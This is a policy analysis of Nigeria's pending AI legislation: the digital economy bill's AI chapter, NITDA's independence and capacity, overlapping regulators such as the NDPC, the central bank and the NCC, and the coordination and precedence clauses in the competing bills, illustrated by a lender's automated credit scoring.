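| AI rules | A line on public bodies' use of AI and a general duty to regulate new technologies | A full chapter on duties, enforcement and sandboxes | A framework for AI agents |
| Risk categories | None | Left to regulations | "About four or five" |
| Fines for companies | At least ₦10 million, or ₦30 million for repeat offences | For AI agents, up to the higher of ₦10 million and 2% of Nigerian revenue | Not stated |
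| Conflict with other laws | The bill overrides them and NITDA takes precedence | No general override clause | Not stated |

The change in fines partly addresses an early criticism. Ibe (2024), in *Lawyers Challenge N10m Fine In Nigeria’s Digital Economy, E-governance Bill*, reported that lawyers at Olisa Agbakoba Legal thought ₦10 million excessive for individuals and small firms. That figure was a minimum for companies in the ministry's draft, but it is part of a maximum in the 2025 text, so NITDA could impose a much smaller penalty.

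Both versions seem to have been circulating when the Assembly held its public hearing in November 2025. TechCabal's *NITDA emerges as Nigeria’s digital super-regulator under new bill* described the override clause from the 2024 draft, while the telecoms operators' association, ALTON, objected to section 82, a number that appears only in the later text. Criticism from that month may therefore concern clauses that the drafters had already removed.

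Less is known about the 2026 version. The objectives that Salisu read out in July 2026 closely match the 2025 text, but according to THISDAY he said the new bill has 78 pages, up from about 60. He also mentioned four or five categories of AI system with different requirements for deployment. Either the drafters have added these categories since the 2025 text, or Salisu was describing regulations he expected NITDA to make.

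### The argument from NITDA, the ministry and Salisu

Communications minister Bosun Tijani's main argument for the bill is economic. At the hearing he presented it as a way to reach the government's target of a $1 trillion economy, and said the digital sector had grown from 16% to 19% of national output, with a target of 21% by 2027, according to TheCable's *Before we get swallowed up in the razzle-dazzle* (2025). Salisu called the law essential for regulatory clarity, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Set to Lead Africa in Digital Economy, E-Governance*. In July 2026 he told the AI summit that it was meant to provide "an enabling framework", and accepted that the text could not be flawless and would need further review.

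NITDA's director-general, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, makes a more general case for regulating early. iAfrica quotes him as saying that "you cannot be ahead of innovation," but that regulation also means "influencing market, economic and societal behaviour" so that people build AI for good. On this view, a regulator doesn't have to predict every new product to set expectations that developers take into account before they build.

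Abiola gives an example of harm that early rules might prevent. An AI system flagged a transaction by Angela Olusola, a trader and mother of three, as suspected fraud and froze her account for two to three days. She had no savings and could not buy food, pay for transport or restock her business. The bill's requirements for human oversight and a way to contest decisions would address such a case if someone enforced them quickly.

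The case for choosing NITDA as the AI regulator is practical. It has an AI centre and experience of reviewing government projects, and companies would deal with one agency for electronic signatures, digital services and AI. A telecoms executive who spoke anonymously to TechCabal supported NITDA's new powers and said there were already "too many agencies performing similar functions". A separate AI commission would make that problem worse.

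### Promoting AI and policing it

IT Edge News' *NITDA's Q2 2026 momentum* (2026), an article favourable to the agency, describes it as both a "development catalyst" and a digital regulator. The 2007 Act supports that description because it directs NITDA both to regulate information technology and to create incentives for its use. Under the bill, NITDA would also have both roles for AI, helping innovators bring systems to market and investigating when something goes wrong.

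In May 2026 the government launched GovGuide Nigeria, a chatbot that helps people use public services. The company Publica AI built it with the communications ministry, Meta and NITDA's AI centre, as Madueke describes. If the chatbot gave people wrong information about their benefits, NITDA would have to investigate a product that its AI centre had helped to build. The bill's definition of an AI agent includes public institutions, so NITDA could also have to enforce the law against itself or its parent ministry.

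Fines would also work badly against public bodies because, as the Olisa Agbakoba lawyers pointed out, an institution would pay them out of government revenue. The lawyers preferred sanctions on the officials responsible, such as demotion or dismissal. The 2025 text lets NITDA order a public body to correct a fault, but it does not create a separate investigator for systems in which NITDA has an interest.

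A new regulator could have the same conflict, since the authority bill also combines grants with audits. In either case, the solution is to separate the two jobs, which lawmakers could do inside NITDA by moving investigations to a unit with its own leadership.

### The minister's influence

Section 82 of the digital economy bill lets the communications minister give NITDA general directives on policy, which the agency must follow. The 2007 Act already contains a similar power. On its face, the wording excludes an order to fine or spare a particular company, because such an order would not be of a "general nature".

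The minister's influence over appointments matters more. The President appoints the director-general and can dismiss them on the minister's recommendation, and the Act lists no grounds that the minister must prove. The President also appoints the chairman and most of the board on the minister's recommendation. The Act, as written in 2007, refers to the minister for science and technology, although NITDA now belongs to the communications ministry. Even without a formal directive, a director-general who wanted to keep the job would have good reason to avoid embarrassing the minister.

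Under the AI chapter, NITDA would also need the minister's approval to classify AI systems by risk, and the minister would publish the annual report on how well the rules were working. A minister who had promoted a government AI project could therefore delay strict rules for that type of system and decide how to present its failures.

ALTON asked lawmakers to revise section 82 so that ministers set policy and the regulator makes its own operational decisions. The civil society group DigiCivic objected that the bill proposes no independent AI commission or review board, and that NITDA could make rules, grant exemptions and enforce the law without enough outside oversight. Accountability Lab Nigeria and other organisations asked the Senate committee to delay the bill and consult further. Under the bill, NITDA "may" publish draft regulations for comment but doesn't have to, which supports the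 groups' concern about rule-making.

TechCabal reported that lawmakers indicated after the hearing that the final version might include amendments to protect regulators' independence. Changing section 82 alone would achieve little, because the Assembly would also have to amend the 2007 Act's rules on dismissal to make NITDA independent in the sense that many supporters of a new commission want.

### Capacity and the 56% figure

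According to Abiola, NITDA found that more than 56% of government IT projects fail to meet expectations because of flaws in procurement, design and implementation. Abiola's article links to a NITDA news item about the inauguration of a multistakeholder group on digital governance, so the figure probably comes from an announcement rather than a published study. Abiola does not say how many projects the figure covers, which years they span, or what counted as meeting expectations.

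The figure covers projects across government, and the institutions that ran them may be to blame for most of the failures. It doesn't measure AI systems in particular or NITDA's ability to regulate private companies. It also doesn't support Abiola's claim that the failures expose consumer data to hackers, because a project can fail by being late or unused without leaking data.

The failed projects raise the question of whether NITDA had cleared them. If it had approved most of them, its reviews were not catching serious design faults, whereas if the institutions had gone ahead without approval, NITDA was not enforcing its strongest existing power. NITDA could reply that this is why it needs the firmer approval power in section 47. Choosing between these explanations would require the failure rates for projects with and without clearance.

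Madueke argues that clearance cannot replace public employees who understand AI, know where its data comes from and can test a system themselves. The bill would let NITDA accredit independent auditors, which would reduce its own testing, but the agency would still need enough skill to recognise a poor audit. It would also have to certify providers of digital signatures, assess every public institution's digital readiness and run the sandboxes. The bill provides no dedicated budget for the AI work.

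Abdullahi's published remarks do not address NITDA's independence or staffing. WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) reports that a programme with Microsoft has reached more than 350,000 Nigerians with AI training. That may give NITDA more people to recruit from, but auditing a bank's credit model takes specialist skills, and NITDA will be competing with the banks for people who have them.

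## Overlapping powers and the criticism of fragmented lawmaking

A lender that uses AI to score loan applicants must already satisfy the NDPC, which regulates its use of personal data. If it holds a banking or payments licence, it must also satisfy the central bank. The council, authority and digital economy bills would each add another regulator. Some critics fear duplicate licences and conflicting orders, while others say the longer Nigeria goes without an AI law, the more people will be harmed.

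### What a lender owes today

Suppose a lender's app collects data from an applicant's phone, calculates a score and rejects anyone below a cut-off, and no employee looks at the application. The applicant is a market trader with a cheap phone who often changes SIM cards. Abiola argues in allAfrica that scoring systems treat such habits as signs of risk because their training data comes mostly from salaried Android users in Lagos. Abiola names no lender or study to support this claim, so the trader is best taken as an illustration.

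Section 37 of the Data Protection Act 2023 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan probably has such an effect. The Act allows exceptions, but Madueke explains in allAfrica that a lender relying on one must still let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

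The word "solely" leaves room for evasion. If an employee clicks a button to confirm each rejection, the lender can say that a person made the decision. Discussing government systems, Madueke argues that review is meaningful only if the reviewer can find out how the system reached its result. An employee who sees only the final score could not do that.

The NDPC's General Application and Implementation Directive, in effect since September 2025, adds more detailed duties. As Buza and Taha describe it, the lender must assess the risks of profiling and automated decisions, test its system in a low-risk setting before launch, and monitor it afterwards. It must stop using a tool whose risks it cannot adequately reduce. The Act also lets the NDPC order a company to stop processing data unlawfully, so a regulator already has the power to halt the scoring.

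Many lenders appear to ignore these rules. In its annual report for 2024, which Madueke quotes, the NDPC calls the lack of real human review "quite notorious in credit scoring". It also records "a strong suspicion" that companies have refused people benefits without telling them the real reason. These remarks carry weight because they come from the regulator responsible, but a suspicion doesn't establish how many cases there are.

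### The central bank's rules

The central bank's AI rules apply to a different part of the lender's business. TechCabal's *Nigeria's CBN writes AI into its anti-money laundering rules* describes new standards that require banks, fintechs and payment companies to use automated systems against money laundering. From March 2028, according to Buza and Taha, these systems must cover customer checks, transaction monitoring, fraud detection and reports to regulators. An independent reviewer must test any AI models every year for accuracy, fairness, bias and declining performance.

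Investigators must also be able to understand why a system raised an alert, the news site Techeconomy reports. The standards encourage "automated risk scoring", but the risk they mean is that a customer is laundering money, not that they will fail to repay a loan. The standards therefore don't seem to cover the trader's credit score. They also don't seem to cover an app lender that the central bank does not regulate.

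The central bank's advice on AI goes further than its rules. In February 2026 it adopted a report that encouraged ethical and transparent AI in financial technology and proposed a workstream on responsible AI in finance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Central Bank of Nigeria adopted report on innovation inclusion and integrity*.

A pending bill would strengthen the central bank's powers over the largest firms. The National Assembly's *Banks and Other Financial Institutions Act (Amendment) Bill, 2025* (2025) would let the bank demand access to the algorithms and model documentation of "systemically important" institutions and send in outside specialists to check their data at the institutions' expense. A small loan app would be unlikely to qualify as systemically important.

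### What each bill would add for the lender

The table compares the lender's current duties with those in the three bills. The last column lists points that the law, the bill or its published summaries do not cover.

| Law or bill | What the lender must or would have to do | Who could stop the system | Silent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Act and directive | Assess, test and monitor the system; offer human review and a way to contest | NDPC | How thorough human review must be |
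| Central bank standards | Have its fraud and money-laundering models validated every year | Central bank, through its supervision of licensed firms | Credit scoring |
| Council bill | Register and get approval; assess impact; disclose data sources and design; tell applicants about the AI and let them contest | The council | Whether a central bank licence or NDPC assessment would count; which regulator prevails |
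| Authority bill | Undergo audits and answer complaints | The authority | Approval before use; notice to applicants; which regulator prevails |
| Digital economy bill, 2025 text | Manage risks, keep records, look for discrimination and explain the system | NITDA, if the risk is imminent or serious | Whether credit scoring is high-risk; which regulator prevails |

The bills would give the trader some new protection. Section 37 lets her contest a refusal but doesn't require the lender to look for bias against people like her. The digital economy bill would require that, and the council bill would add a ban on discriminatory systems and a regulator that could order compensation. Both bills would also repeat existing duties. Under the council bill, for example, the lender might have to assess the same model for both the NDPC and the council, unless the two agreed to accept a single document.

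Giving several regulators the power to stop the scoring system would burden the lender, but their orders would not necessarily conflict. No law requires the lender to use AI for credit decisions, so it could comply with every order by switching the system off and assessing applicants manually.

Fraud detection is more difficult because the central bank's standards will require automated systems. If the council refused to approve a bank's fraud model, or NITDA suspended it, a bank that complied would fail to meet the central bank's standards until it had a replacement. According to Abiola, 87.5% of fintech companies use AI for fraud detection, so such a conflict could affect much of the industry. The published accounts of the bills do not explain how a company should resolve the conflict.

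### Telecoms and other sectors

The Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC), which regulates telecoms, has included AI in its Internet Code of Practice. Buza and Taha report that internet providers would have to notify the NCC before using AI that affects how they manage their networks or deal with customers. They would also have to tell customers when they use AI to handle complaints. Providers would not need the NCC's approval, so this duty is much lighter than registration under the council bill.

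The code's AI rules were due to start in August 2026. In July the communications ministry told regulators to maintain the status quo on internet platforms and other cross-cutting digital issues until it produced a harmonised national policy. By early August the NCC had not announced whether it would postpone the code. Internet providers therefore did not know whether the AI rules would start on time, even though the National Assembly had not created a new regulator.

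The ministry's instruction coordinated agencies by preventing one from moving ahead of a common policy, but it also delayed or threatened to delay a protection for consumers. A communications minister could not settle a dispute with the central bank this way, because the ministry does not control the central bank.

Other regulators have narrower roles. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires firms that give automated investment advice to guard against faults and bias in their algorithms, according to *AI Watch*, a guide to AI regulation by the law firm White & Case. The firms must also explain the algorithms' limits to clients in writing. The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission can act against AI-enabled platforms under general consumer law.

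### The case for coordination

A third approach would leave each regulator in charge of its own sector and require them to coordinate. The central bank would supervise AI in banking, the NCC would supervise it in telecoms, and the NDPC would protect personal data in both. White & Case describe a similar arrangement in the United Kingdom, where existing regulators apply five shared AI principles. Companies deal with regulators they already know, but the regulators may interpret the same principle differently.

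Support for coordination in Nigeria is broad but vague. allAfrica's *Stakeholders Push for Collaborative Ai Governance to Power Digital Economy* (2026) reports that officials, regulators, lawyers, academics and civil society groups called for a "collaborative approach" at the July 2026 AI summit in Lagos. The article names two speakers. Senator Salisu promoted his own bill, and Oluseyi Adisa, a co-founder of T&A Legal, the law firm that hosted the summit, said Nigeria's framework should be evidence-based and should not be "imported wholesale from another jurisdiction".

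According to the reports, neither speaker proposed that existing regulators keep authority over their sectors. Salisu's bill would make NITDA the lead regulator, so his presence suggests that participants understood "collaborative" differently. It could mean several regulators with equal standing, or one lead agency that consults the others.

The summit report describes no mechanism for coordination. Regulators would at least need to decide who leads on a shared case, whether one impact assessment can satisfy several of them, and what a company should do when their orders conflict. A written agreement between the NDPC and the central bank could settle all three questions for the lender. It would need a new Act only if it changed either regulator's legal powers.

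Coordination would help less where a product escapes every regulator. Abiola reports that AI screening tools missed more than 1,247 tuberculosis cases and misclassified 342 high-risk pregnancies, and links 186 preventable deaths to AI diagnostic errors. The tools were registered as "wellness" apps, not as medical devices with the national food and drug agency. A regulator responsible for all AI could look for products that avoid scrutiny this way, but so could the food and drug agency if it judged apps by what they do rather than by their label.

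### Related data and platform bills

Buza and Taha list several proposals besides the AI bills that could affect the same lender. HB 2436, introduced in July 2025, would make app developers register with the NDPC and assess their data protection risks every year. HB 2389 would create a fintech commission. If the Assembly passed these two and the council bill, a licensed lender could need a central bank licence, a fintech licence, registration with the NDPC and approval from the AI council.

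Adaramola identifies a more direct conflict between the Data Protection Act and the Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill of 2025, probably the bill Buza and Taha list as SB 722. The bill would require foreign digital companies to keep Nigerian users' data in Nigeria and get NITDA's approval before sending it abroad. The Act lets companies transfer data without prior permission if they have suitable safeguards. A company could comply with both by getting NITDA's approval for each transfer, but it would lose the freedom the Act gives.

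That bill would also make foreign companies that train AI on Nigerian data pay 2% of their Nigerian revenue into an AI development fund. Anyone running an AI company in Nigeria would have to do at least 30% of their research using Nigerian data inside the country. If the lender rented its scoring model from a foreign firm, these provisions might lead that firm to raise its prices or leave the market.

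Some proposals would regulate AI in particular industries. HB 2198 covers diagnostic tools and telemedicine, while HB 2204 could bring the pricing systems of ride-hailing apps under a licensing scheme. HB 2559 would require a performer's written consent for commercial use of an AI copy of their voice or likeness. Sector bills can be more precise than a general AI law, but a hospital's diagnostic tool could still fall under both HB 2198 and a general law.

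### Fears of duplicate licences

TechCabal reports that an unnamed AI industry executive fears the council's powers would overlap with those of NITDA, the NDPC, the NCC and the central bank. The executive has a commercial reason to prefer fewer regulators, but the bill gives this prediction some support because it does not settle how the council would relate to existing bodies.

The fintech commission bill contains the clearest textual evidence of duplication. According to WeeTracker's *Confusion & Controversy Trail Nigeria's Rush Of Laws On AI, EV & Fintech* (2025), one section would bar a company from offering any fintech service without the commission's licence, even if it already held one from the central bank. The technology analyst Olumuyiwa Olowogboyega pointed out that the bill also mentions payments for radio spectrum, which makes no sense for fintech companies, and took this as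 a sign that the drafters had copied from telecoms law.

Austin Okpagu, who runs the payments company Verto in Nigeria, was more favourable. He told WeeTracker that a fintech commission could be "highly beneficial" if it consolidated the work of existing bodies, but would slow companies' entry to the market if it only added another layer of regulation. His forecast was about fintech, but the same test applies to AI. A new AI regulator would simplify the lender's position only if the Assembly also removed or reduced another regulator's role.

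A commentary in BusinessDay predicts that the digital economy bill will shift power from the central bank to NITDA, because the bill lets NITDA set standards for digital platforms and electronic records. The commentary overstates the change when it says the central bank has until now made "all the rules" for financial services, because the NDPC already regulates how lenders use personal data. Still, NITDA's standards could affect systems that banks now design mainly to satisfy the central bank.

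### The complaint about delay

In allAfrica's *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026), Godwin Agaba Ochube criticises both fragmentation and delay. Ochube counts at least nine regulators with overlapping powers over digital activity and says they have no formal way to coordinate. He argues that companies can exploit the gaps while ordinary people bear the consequences. The article draws on a policy paper by the Center for Fiscal Transparency and Public Integrity and on reports of deepfake investment scams and sexualised images of women.

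These harms are real, but Ochube's description of a "complete legal vacuum" is overstated. Section 37 of the Data Protection Act expressly mentions profiling, although Ochube says algorithmic profiling largely falls outside the Act's enforcement. The criticism is stronger for biased results, because a right to contest one refusal does little to correct a model that rejects thousands of similar applicants.

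Ochube also answers the objection that Nigeria should not regulate a technology it did not develop. The country already regulates foreign-made medicines, aircraft and telecoms equipment for safety. That is a good reason to regulate AI, but not to have a single AI regulator, because Nigeria uses different agencies for medicines, aviation and telecoms.

The NDPC's findings on credit scoring complicate the case for urgency, because the trader already has a right to human review and lenders ignore it. A new Act that repeated the right would not help her unless the regulator had the staff and will to enforce it. Prior approval could help, because the council could refuse a biased model before a lender used it to reject anyone, but only if the council could recognise the bias from the lender's application.

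### Clauses on coordination, precedence and repeal

The 2024 draft of the digital economy bill, from the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, addressed conflicting laws most directly. Its Clause 62 is headed "Supremacy of National Digital Economy and E-Governance Act". As TechCabal describes it, NITDA's jurisdiction would have taken precedence over conflicting provisions in other laws on digital technologies. A court would still have had to decide whether banking law counted as a law on digital technologies when it applied to a bank's AI.

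The 2025 text drops the general override. One of its objectives, in the National Assembly's wording, is to "reform, harmonise, and amend existing legislation as necessary". An objective can guide a court's interpretation, but it does not repeal the central bank's powers or rank one regulator above another.

Adaramola explains that the text requires companies that develop or deploy AI to cooperate with both NITDA and the NDPC on data protection. This duty would not oblige the regulators themselves to share information, agree on a single assessment or avoid conflicting orders. Adaramola mentions no similar duty involving the central bank.

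The council bill requires compliance with the Data Protection Act, so the Act would continue to apply. But published summaries of the council, authority and commission bills mention no clause on precedence, repeal or coordination between regulators. The memorandum to Munir's 2025 House AI bill, published by the Nigerian National Assembly, does not mention other regulators. The unpublished full texts may contain such clauses.

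### Where the positions part

Those who support a new body and those who support an existing one disagree partly about why protection has failed. If regulators lack the necessary powers, Parliament could give those powers to either body. If regulators have the powers but don't use them, as the credit-scoring evidence suggests, a new body would help only if it enforced the rules better.

The choice between one lead regulator and several depends on which mistakes lawmakers most want to avoid. A central bank supervisor is more likely to know that suspending a fraud model could expose customers to theft, while a single AI regulator is more likely to notice that one flawed model is rejecting both loan applicants and job candidates. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by letting one agency set minimum rules and sector regulators enforce them, but the bill would have to state who decides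 when they disagree.

Merging the House's bills cannot settle this, because the merged text leaves out both the Senate's commission bill and the digital economy bill. A conference committee can reconcile two versions of one bill, but it has no ordinary role in reconciling separate bills on the same subject.

The Assembly could therefore pass the digital economy bill and a separate AI commission bill without choosing between them. Courts generally try to give effect to both Acts, and treat the later one as replacing the earlier only if the two cannot be reconciled. A lender can register with a commission and also keep records for NITDA, so a court would probably require it to do both. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to add a clause to whichever bill passed second, expressly transferring NITDA's AI powers or limiting the new commission's role.
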